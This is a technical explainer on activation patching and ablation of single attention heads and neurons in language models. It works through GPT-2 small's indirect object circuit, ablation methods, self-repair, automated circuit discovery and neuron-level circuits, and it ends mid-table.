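# Activation patching of single attention heads and neurons in optimised inference graphs

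## What does it mean to patch a head or a neuron?

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network, replaces one of its internal values, often with the value from a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. If replacing one value flips the answer and replacing its neighbours does not, the researcher has causal evidence about where the answer comes from. The method is standard in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts and steps that a person can follow. They usually use patching to find a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour.

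In a language model, the components of interest are mostly attention heads and neurons. Optimised inference software computes many of these at once, which makes it awkward to change only one. It is also not obvious that a layer has separable heads and neurons, so some arithmetic has to come first.

### A layer as a sum

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The running example is GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters on which researchers developed much of the field's method. It keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. Together these vectors form the residual stream, a table of shape *N* × 768 for an input of *N* tokens. The model has twelve layers, each made of an attention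 layer followed by an MLP (a small feed-forward network). Each of these two parts takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to produce the logits.

Each attention layer has twelve heads. Each head multiplies its input by three 768 × 64 matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector of width 64 for every position. It takes the dot products of the queries with the keys, scales them, and applies a softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The result is an *N* × *N* table of attention weights. The head uses each row of weights to average the value vectors, which gives a head output of shape *N* × 64. The layer then joins the twelve head outputs side by side into 12 × 64 = 768 columns, multiplies the result by a 768 × 768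 matrix called the output projection, and adds a bias.

Written this way, the heads look thoroughly mixed. But take one position, call the head outputs there $r^1, \dots, r^{12}$ (row vectors of width 64), and cut the output projection $W_O$ into twelve horizontal blocks of shape 64 × 768, one for each head. Every coordinate of the product is a sum over 768 terms, and those terms can be grouped by the head they belong to:

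$$[r^1, r^2, \dots, r^{12}]\,W_O + b_O \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{12} r^h W_O^h \;+\; b_O$$

This is the first of two identities that everything else depends on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses it to argue that heads are independent and additive, because each could run alone, multiply its output $r^h$ by its own block $W_O^h$ and add the result to the residual stream. The paper leaves out biases for simplicity, but each attention layer in GPT-2 has an output bias that belongs to no single head. The product $r^h W_O^h$, of width 768, is the head's contribution. Some papers call this product the head's output, so it helps to check whether a given result concerns $r^h$ or $r^h W_O^h$.

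The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies its input by a 768 × 3,072 matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function called GELU, roughly a smooth version of "replace negative numbers by zero". The result is a hidden vector of 3,072 numbers. Each of these numbers, $a_i$, is the activation of one neuron. A second matrix, of shape 3,072 × 768, maps the hidden vector back to the width of the stream. If $w_i$ is row *i* of that second matrix, then

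$$a\,W_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{3072} a_i\, w_i \;+\; b_{\text{out}}$$

So each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the input only determines how much of it the neuron adds. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) used this form to describe an MLP as a memory, in which a neuron's input weights are a key and its output vector is the stored value. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied this reading to newer models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. Many of those models use a gated MLP, in which a second projection of the input multiplies the activations element by element, so $a_i$ is the product of the two and the sum is otherwise unchanged.

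The effect of a patch follows from these two identities. Replacing head output $r^h$ with another vector $\tilde r^h$ changes the residual stream at that position by exactly $(\tilde r^h - r^h)W_O^h$ and leaves the layer's other eleven contributions unchanged. Replacing a neuron's activation changes the stream by $(\tilde a_i - a_i)w_i$. Later layers then compute on the altered stream, and the experiment measures their response.

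For example, a toy layer has two heads of width 1 and a residual stream of width 2. At some position, the first head outputs 2 and the second outputs 3. The first head's block of the output projection is the row (1, 4), the second's is (2, −1), and the bias is (0.5, 0).

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: 2 × (1, 4) | 2 | 8 |
| Head 2: 3 × (2, −1) | 6 | −3 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 0 |
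| Layer output | 8.5 | 5 |

Removing head 1 means setting its output to 0 before the projection, which changes the layer output to (6.5, −3). Patching head 1 with the value 5 from another input adds 3 × (1, 4) to the original layer output and gives (11.5, 17). Zeroing the first coordinate of the layer's output gives (0, 5), which does not remove head 1. It deletes everything head 2 and the bias contributed to that coordinate, and it leaves the larger part of head 1's contribution, the 8 in the second coordinate.

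This mistake raises no error in GPT-2, because the concatenated head outputs and the layer's output both have width 768. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found it while auditing an existing implementation and compared the faulty version with a correct one. On a simple copying task, across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects from the two versions had almost no correlation (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Results were similar in a second, smaller model. The comparison covers only one model family and one task, but there is no algebraic reason to expect closer agreement in other models or tasks.

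### The three runs

The standard procedure uses two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the indirect object identification task as an example. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces only the second "John" with "Mary", so the correct continuation becomes "John".

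1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one chosen value with the one saved from the clean run. Let the rest of the computation proceed, and record the output.

At a single position, the chosen value is a vector of 64 numbers for a head and one number for a neuron. A sweep repeats the third run for each head or neuron of interest.

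Patching cannot reveal what the two prompts share. Both of Nanda's prompts call for a name, so heads that only establish that a name comes next have much the same output in both runs, and patching them has little effect. This selectivity is deliberate, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard it as the chief advantage of patching over deleting a component, which disturbs everything the component does. However, a result holds only for the contrast that the prompts set up.

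Researchers usually score the third run by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known circuit analysis of GPT-2 small, studied this task and measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name over 100,000 sentences. That is equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. Researchers often report a patch's effect as the fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that it recovers. For example, if the clean run scores 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run −1, the patch has recovered 2 of the 6 points, or a third.

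The logit difference suits this work because the contributions of heads and neurons roughly add up in logits, though not in probabilities. Each head and neuron adds a vector to the stream, as in the sums above, and the logits are a linear function of the stream apart from the final normalisation. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same +2 on a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is coarser still. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of some small additions right and 99.5% of the copying examples. An ablation cannot lower an accuracy of 0.0%, and near 99.5% it can cut the model's confidence considerably without changing any answers. The logit difference also rises when a patch merely lowers the wrong answer's logit, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

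One can also patch corrupted values into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call patching clean values into a corrupted run denoising. Denoising tests whether a value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if A and B are both correct. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone does nothing, since B is still correct, but restoring A alone is enough. *PatchLens* (2026), a presentation of the technique for non-experts, infers from an unchanged output after a clean-to-corrupted patch that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The first case shows that this does not follow, because the information may be exactly where the researcher patched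 and still have no effect while the other component is corrupted.

### Nodes and edges

In the patches described so far, everything downstream of the patched component receives the changed value. Researchers often want to know more specifically whether a head matters because of what it adds directly to the model's output or because a later head uses what it computes.

It helps to draw the computation as a graph. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) represents functions as nodes and the values that pass between them as edges. Its running example is a two-layer network in which each layer, $f_0$ and $f_1$, adds its result to a stream. With $A = f_0(x) + x$, the output is $f_1(A) + A$, so the first layer's result reaches the output both through $f_1$ and directly.

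Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, and the input is 1. Then $f_0$ gives 2, $A$ is 3, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. On an input of 0, $f_0$ gives 0. Patching the node $f_0$ with that value makes $A$ equal to 1 everywhere, and the output falls to 1 + 1 = 2. Patching only the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ changes only what $f_1$ receives, so the output is 1 + 3 = 4. Patching only the direct edge to the output gives 9 + 1 = 10. Of the total drop of 10, 8 comes through the second layer and 2 goes straight to the output. The two parts add up exactly because this network ends in a plain sum, which is not quite true of a real model with normalisation.

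In a transformer, an edge runs from an earlier head or neuron to a later one, and a later head can receive the change in its queries, keys or values. The simplest way to patch such an edge, which Nanda describes, is to subtract the sender's contribution from the receiver's copy of the residual stream and add the sender's contribution from the other run, leaving every other component's input unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique under the name path patching, used four forward passes. They saved the activations on both inputs, ran the model with all heads frozen except the sender, recorded the receiver's resulting input, and inserted only that input in a final run. They let the MLPs between the two heads recompute, so their "direct" path from one head to another includes paths through those MLPs.

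Node patching needs only the head's output, which is the 64 numbers before the projection. Nanda's method of patching an edge needs the head's contribution after the projection as a separate vector, which ordinary model code never computes.

### What to put in the component's place

Ablation is a form of patching that removes a component's information instead of swapping in a specific alternative. The component's value must still be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement determines which question the experiment answers.

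| Ablation | Replacement value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | its average over a reference set of inputs | What happens without the part that varies from input to input? |
| Resample | its value on an independently drawn input | What happens if the component responds to some other text? |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage | How well could the model do without the component? |

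Replacing a head's output with zero is the easiest option to implement but the hardest to justify, because the output's average is usually well away from zero. That average contributes $\bar r^h W_O^h$, which acts like an extra bias that later layers can depend on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes a head's output as a mean plus a variation around it, so that zero ablation removes both and mean ablation removes only the variation. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and used means instead.

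A mean activation depends on which sentences it is averaged over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, averaging separately for each template, to keep the grammar but remove the information that a name is repeated. An average over sentences from the task itself would still have contained the information those sentences share, including that repetition.

With resampling, the component takes a value that the model does produce, but that may contradict all the activations around it. Papers use the term "resample ablation" differently. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use it only for an independent draw, as the table does, and call a replacement from a matched prompt "counterfactual ablation". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for the matched prompt.

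Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt a model's performance. The replacement deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation is designed to limit spoofing. It uses gradient descent to find the constant that brings the ablated model's predictions closest to those of the intact model. Because the constant is the same for every input, it still deletes all the information the component carried about the input.

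For the median component on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, but Li and Janson take the size of the gap to mean that most of the damage measured by the older methods for a typical head or MLP layer is spoofing. The methods also rank components differently. The rank correlation with matched-prompt patching was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

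The choice seems to matter little in two studies that ablated components already selected for strong effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference well within the spread between runs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero, mean and counterfactual ablation on neurons of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With all three methods, removing the neurons tied to a domain hurt performance in that domain more than removing those tied to other domains. But the median component in Li and Janson's comparison has a weak effect, which the artefact can easily exceed. Zero ablation therefore looks like a poor default for a search that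 must rank every head.

### The graph that the computer runs

Analysts draw the graphs used in the path-patching literature, but the computer works through a different one, the inference graph. This is the network of operations and tensors (arrays of numbers) that a runtime executes to compute the model's output. Each node is an operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. An operator's result is materialised if the runtime writes it to memory as a tensor, where other code can read or replace it. Fusion replaces several operators with one that computes the same result without storing the values in between. For example, GPT-2's MLP consists of five operators before fusion: multiply by the first matrix, add a bias, apply GELU, multiply by the second matrix, and add a bias. If the first three are fused, the *N* × 3,072 table of values before GELU is never stored in memory, but the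 table of neuron activations after GELU still is. If all five are fused, neither table is stored.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that one can draw the same computation in more or less detail by expanding nodes or combining them. An analyst who wants to patch single heads expands the attention layer into twelve heads. Engineers usually keep the heads combined. Elhage and colleagues remark that this concatenated form is popular because one large matrix multiplication is more efficient than many small ones. The expanded form also takes more memory. For a prompt of 100 tokens, one MLP layer of GPT-2 small adds 76,800 numbers to the residual stream, but storing each neuron's contribution separately would take about 236 million.

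Patching a node requires only the factor in front, $r^h$ or $a_i$, and not the separate contributions. In a plain implementation, that factor is stored as a slice of a larger tensor, and Huang's corrected ablation changes such a slice. An optimised implementation may not store the factor this way. Some attention kernels, for instance, never store the full table of attention weights. The two identities hold in either case because they describe the function that the model computes, and every correct program for that function satisfies them (up to rounding), whether or not it computes the terms one by one. So although a head's contribution is a separate term in the algebra, the running program may not have any tensor in which to change it.

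## Why is ablating a whole layer not enough to find a circuit?

Ablating a whole attention layer measures the total effect of its heads, and very different sets of heads can produce the same total. Researchers therefore need to reach single heads to find a circuit, even though a whole layer's output is usually easier to reach because the layer adds it to the residual stream as a single tensor.

### What the total hides

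Suppose a model prefers the right name by a logit difference of 4.0. In one layer, head A raises the logit difference by 3.0, head B lowers it by 2.5, and the other heads don't affect it. Assume for now that both heads write directly to the output and that nothing later in the model changes in response to an ablation.

| Ablated | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | |
| Whole layer | 3.5 | −0.5 |
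| Head A | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Head B | 6.5 | +2.5 |

Ranking layers by their effect would place this layer below one whose only active head adds 0.6, even though the model would lose three quarters of its preference for the right name without head A. Measuring the layer more precisely does not help, because any two head effects that sum to 0.5 give the same result.

Ablating a whole layer can also hide the fact that its heads do different jobs, even when they all help. Suppose head C copies a name to the output, head D in the same layer sends a later head, F, information about which name to avoid, and each adds 1.0 to the model's score. Ablating the layer lowers the score by 2.0, just as it would if a single head contributed the full 2.0. Patching edges between whole layers shows that the layer affects both F and the output, but not that different heads are responsible. It can also suggest routes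 that do not exist. If an earlier head E influences only C, the graph still has an edge from E's layer to this one and another from this one to F's layer. Together, these edges look like a route from E to F, although nothing from E reaches F through this layer.

Patching each token position separately would distinguish C from D if they worked at different positions, but not if both worked at the last token, where a model computes its answer.

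### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, made head-level circuits a standard goal. The work is old now, but researchers still use the study's list of heads as an answer key.

The researchers made the prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 and with everyday places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases and gave it an average probability of 49%. The researchers then worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they patched only the direct path to the output, using values from their three-name sentences.

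Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the right name, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the researchers passed names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time for these three "name movers" and less than 20% of the time for an average head. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These "negative name movers" also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes.

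Next, patching the paths into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct the name movers to the right name. Patching the paths into those four heads' values then led to heads that detect the repeated name. The final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the right name to the output |
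| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers away from the repeated subject |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by a different route |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Supply the information that induction heads need |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

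Layer 10 combines both of the invented examples. It holds a name mover (10.0), a negative name mover (10.7) and four of the eight backups, all of which act at the last token. The arena-in-12-weeks course page *Finding circuits in language models* tracks how the logit difference builds up through the model on eight prompts. Almost all of it arrives at attention layer 9, and layers 10 and 11 then reduce it. Layer 10 therefore appears to work against the right answer based on its total effect, which gives no sign that the layer contains one of the three main heads that produce that answer.

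The circuit passed some tests and failed others. When every head outside it was replaced by its mean output, the model's logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so it kept 87%. Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a circuit matches the full model on this measure. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model. A circuit can score well on faithfulness because the effects of omitting a helpful head and a harmful one cancel, much as the effects of two heads can cancel within a layer.

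The researchers therefore also tested completeness, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model has the same effect. The smaller circuit did clearly worse when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the 26-head circuit and the full model, so that circuit also leaves out something the model can use.

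Still, the account predicted a weakness. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence that repeated the subject's name did not. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

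Ablating any single MLP layer except the first left the model able to do the task, but ablating all the later MLP layers together made it fail. Ablating only one layer at a time would therefore have missed the later layers' combined role.

### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand means running many rounds of patching and deciding after each what to test next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated these rounds with an algorithm called ACDC. Its graph has nodes for whole MLP layers and for the queries, keys and values of each head. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards:

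1. Take one edge into the current node and replace what passes along it with the value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model, using a quantity called KL divergence.
3. If the divergence has grown by less than a set threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for every other edge into the node, then move to an earlier node.

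ACDC's best-known result is on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. An earlier manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in that study's circuit.

ACDC did less well on the indirect object task. The manual circuit has 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction. One ACDC run took eight minutes on a single GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit and together sufficient for the task. It missed both negative name movers, which appeared only in a run with a much lower threshold. That run kept 443 of 32,923 edges and included heads that the manual study had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

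When the researchers set ACDC to maximise the logit difference instead, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, because deleting a negative head's edge raises the logit difference and the algorithm always accepts the deletion. Testing components separately therefore does not help if the score does not distinguish harmful components from useless ones.

Heads may not be the smallest useful unit either. In a small model that completes Python documentation, an earlier study had found that one head, 1.4, does two different jobs at two token positions. ACDC could not distinguish them, because each of its nodes covered all positions. (Some questions require going down to neurons or learned features, at a much higher cost.)

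### What newer work found

ACDC is now also a historical baseline. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares newer search methods on four models, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 small is one of the four, but it is of little use outside the indirect object task because it gets 92% of those prompts right but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions.

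The benchmark scores circuits in two ways because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims. The first score is higher when a circuit includes components that improve performance. The second measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so it counts harmful components too. In the cancellation example, a circuit with head A alone does better on the first score, but a circuit also needs head B to do well on the second.

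On the second score, where 0 is perfect, random circuits got 0.75 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Circuits built by ranking nodes got 0.27 to 0.38, and the best edge-based methods got 0.02 to 0.03. Part of this gap arises because including a node counts all its outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. Edge-based methods are therefore better for finding a small circuit, but their better scores don't show that node effects are wrong.

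Exact patching of every edge did best on GPT-2 small, with a score of 0.02. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, much worse than the 0.01 reached by a method that estimates the effects from gradients. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain some of the difference. They also warn that even exact effects, measured one edge at a time, may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together.

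Kadem and Zheng (2026) raise the same problem for heads in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They find good evidence that heads specialise, but also that a model can lose most of its heads without catastrophic damage. When either of two heads can do a job alone, scoring each head separately doesn't show that the model needs at least one of them.

Some recent experiments therefore ablate heads in groups and compare the damage with that from ablating random groups. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) zeroes the top-ranked heads in sets of increasing size, up to half of all heads, with five random selections at each size. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also uses random heads as a control, but the ablation it describes would make a head output a plain average of its value vectors instead of removing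 its output. It replaces all of a head's attention scores with the same large negative number. This is meant to bring the attention weights close to zero, but a softmax turns equal scores into equal weights.

Huang used stricter controls on GPT-2 small, comparing each head with random heads and with others in the same layer, on data not used to select it. Five heads had larger effects than both baselines. However, the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust, so even a well-controlled effect may come from a head that the model needs for many tasks.

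Components with opposing effects also seem to be common outside GPT-2 small. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a measurement by Oskin across 18 models, in which contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times those in favour. If that holds up, a layer's net effect is very weak evidence of the size of the effects inside it.

### When the model compensates

The tables of invented effects assumed that an ablation doesn't change what later components do. Heads in the same layer can't affect one another, since they run in parallel, but they can affect every later component. In the indirect object study, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. The eight backup heads had started to copy the name, and the negative name movers suppressed it less. One of the negative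 name movers, 10.7, began to increase the logit difference.

Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two quantities. The first is a head's direct effect, the part of the correct token's logit that the head itself writes. The second is the change in that logit when they ablate the head and let the rest of the model run:

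$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 and ablation removes that effect, the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and measured how much later components made up for each head's lost contribution. Many heads in later layers showed some of this repair. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the lost contribution, so that the model did better without the head. A constant correction factor therefore can't recover a head's true effect from its ablation score.

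Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head with nothing but this normalisation after it

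$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A logit difference is affected less, because the same rescaling enlarges a difference of 3.56 by only 0.07. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though elsewhere they give 30% as its share of the repair, and they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation made the problem worse. For one late head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank in every case with zero ablation and in about 91% of cases with resampling.

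Another mechanism is erasure. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair after ablating the name movers to the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which had less to suppress. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and argues that the apparent repair on this task reflects opposition already present in the intact model, because all seven heads that fit its quantitative law are such "counterweights".

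In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in language models and found that other layers made up for the loss. Ablating layers instead of single heads therefore does not avoid self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because the models in *The Hydra Effect* were trained without it.

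The main danger of single ablations in a circuit search is that they rank heads in the wrong order. A primary head looks weak because other heads compensate when it is removed, and a backup looks irrelevant because it does little until the primary head is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different methods find the eight backup name movers, measured by the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Single ablation scored 0.603, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Comparing the heads before and after removing the three name movers raised the score to 0.941. This method needs the primary heads as input, and the reference labels favour it somewhat because Wang and colleagues also found the backups by ablating the name movers.

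Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery can still work despite self-repair. Finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs to it, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head can lose much of its apparent effect and still stand out. This argument is reasonable for the strongest heads on most tasks, but weaker for borderline heads and for narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers. In those cases, researchers have to ablate heads in combination as well as individually, or patch single paths while holding the rest of the model fixed.

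### Where coarse patching is enough

Coarse patching is still useful. The usual first experiment replaces the whole residual stream at one layer and one token position, then repeats this for every layer and position. For the 14-token prompt about John and Mary, that takes 12 × 14 = 168 patched runs of GPT-2 small, while patching every head at every position would take 2,016. The coarse sweep also needs only the residual stream, which is much easier to reach in most programs than the output of one head.

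In the sweep on the indirect object task, according to arena-in-12-weeks, patching early layers restores the answer mainly at the repeated name, while patching from around layer 7 restores it at the last token. The information must therefore move between those positions at about that depth. The four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so a researcher can use this result to start with the 24 heads in those layers instead of all 144. A layer where patching has no effect is harder to rule out, because it may contain heads whose effects cancel.

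Patching whole vectors can also locate a particular piece of information. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models answering multiple-choice questions first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. Replacing the entire residual stream at one token isolated one of these steps in some layers, but it did poorly on average because the same vector often carries information from both steps.

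A layer-level map is enough for some purposes. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream, and probing trains a small classifier to read information from the stream. Both normally operate on the whole stream at a given layer and position, so researchers using them don't need to know which head wrote the information there.

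## When must patching go finer than heads, and what does the search cost?

Single heads are too coarse when one head performs several functions or when the relevant computation happens in an MLP. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs hold two thirds of each layer's weights, yet a circuit made of heads either treats each MLP as one block or leaves it out. Patching smaller units raises the number of possible patches from hundreds to millions, so researchers usually estimate the effects first and run only the most promising patches.

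### Heads with several jobs

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes-or-no questions. One set of heads, called concordance heads, attends from the colour back to "banana" when the prompt describes a banana as yellow. A different set, called discordance heads, does so when the prompt describes it as red. Scaling the output of one of these heads could flip the model's answer. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Ablating a concordance head on the banana prompts could therefore show that the head matters for those prompts, but not that it specialises in colours.

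A head can also do the same job with different inputs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the indirect object task one prompt at a time in three small models. They looked for signals, the parts of earlier components' outputs that make a head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended heavily on the order of the names. Across the four languages they compared, the circuits shared components, but the signals were often specific to one language. Two prompts can therefore give the same list of heads even though the model finds the name differently.

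One way to separate such jobs is to patch a head's queries, keys and values individually, as ACDC does, or to patch it at one token only. Another is to patch a single direction within its output. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, the patch replaces $r^h$ with

$$r^h + \big((\tilde r^h - r^h)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

which changes the head's output along $u$ and nowhere else. This needs the same 64 numbers as patching the whole head, so any program that exposes the head output also allows the finer patch. The hard part is choosing $u$.

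### Circuits made of neurons

For a long time, few researchers built circuits from neurons, because they expected each behaviour to be spread over too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on Llama 3.1 8B with subject-verb agreement. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each of four sentence types, they scored every neuron on 300 pairs of prompts using a gradient-based estimate. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced all the others with their mean activations, and measured how much of the logit difference remained on 40 new pairs.

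About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. The search covered only neurons, so the attention layers still ran in full. The result therefore shows how concentrated the MLPs' part in the task is, but does not give a complete circuit.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the wrong tensor, treating each coordinate of the MLP's output as a unit. These coordinates mix components, as they did in the toy layer with two heads. Circuits built from them were about 100 times larger than those built from activations before the second matrix. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which encourages the model to keep different information in different neurons.

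They also traced a two-step question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model output the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. These effects are causal, but they concern neurons that the researchers chose for being easy to describe. The roles of the other 234 are less clear, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret.

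Another approach searches for heads and neurons together. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, give every block, head and neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and compute its value as

$$h = m\,h^{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,h^{\text{corrupted}}$$

A mask of 0 patches the component from the corrupted prompt as usual, and a mask of 1 leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to match the full model's output and favour the right answer, with a penalty for every component kept. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and removing a block also removes everything inside it.

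On GPT-2 small, the results were much smaller than those of Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns masks for edges. Edge Pruning kept all twelve MLPs on every task. The last two columns give the KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better.

| Task | Heads kept (of 144) | Neurons kept (of 36,864) | Node pruning | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
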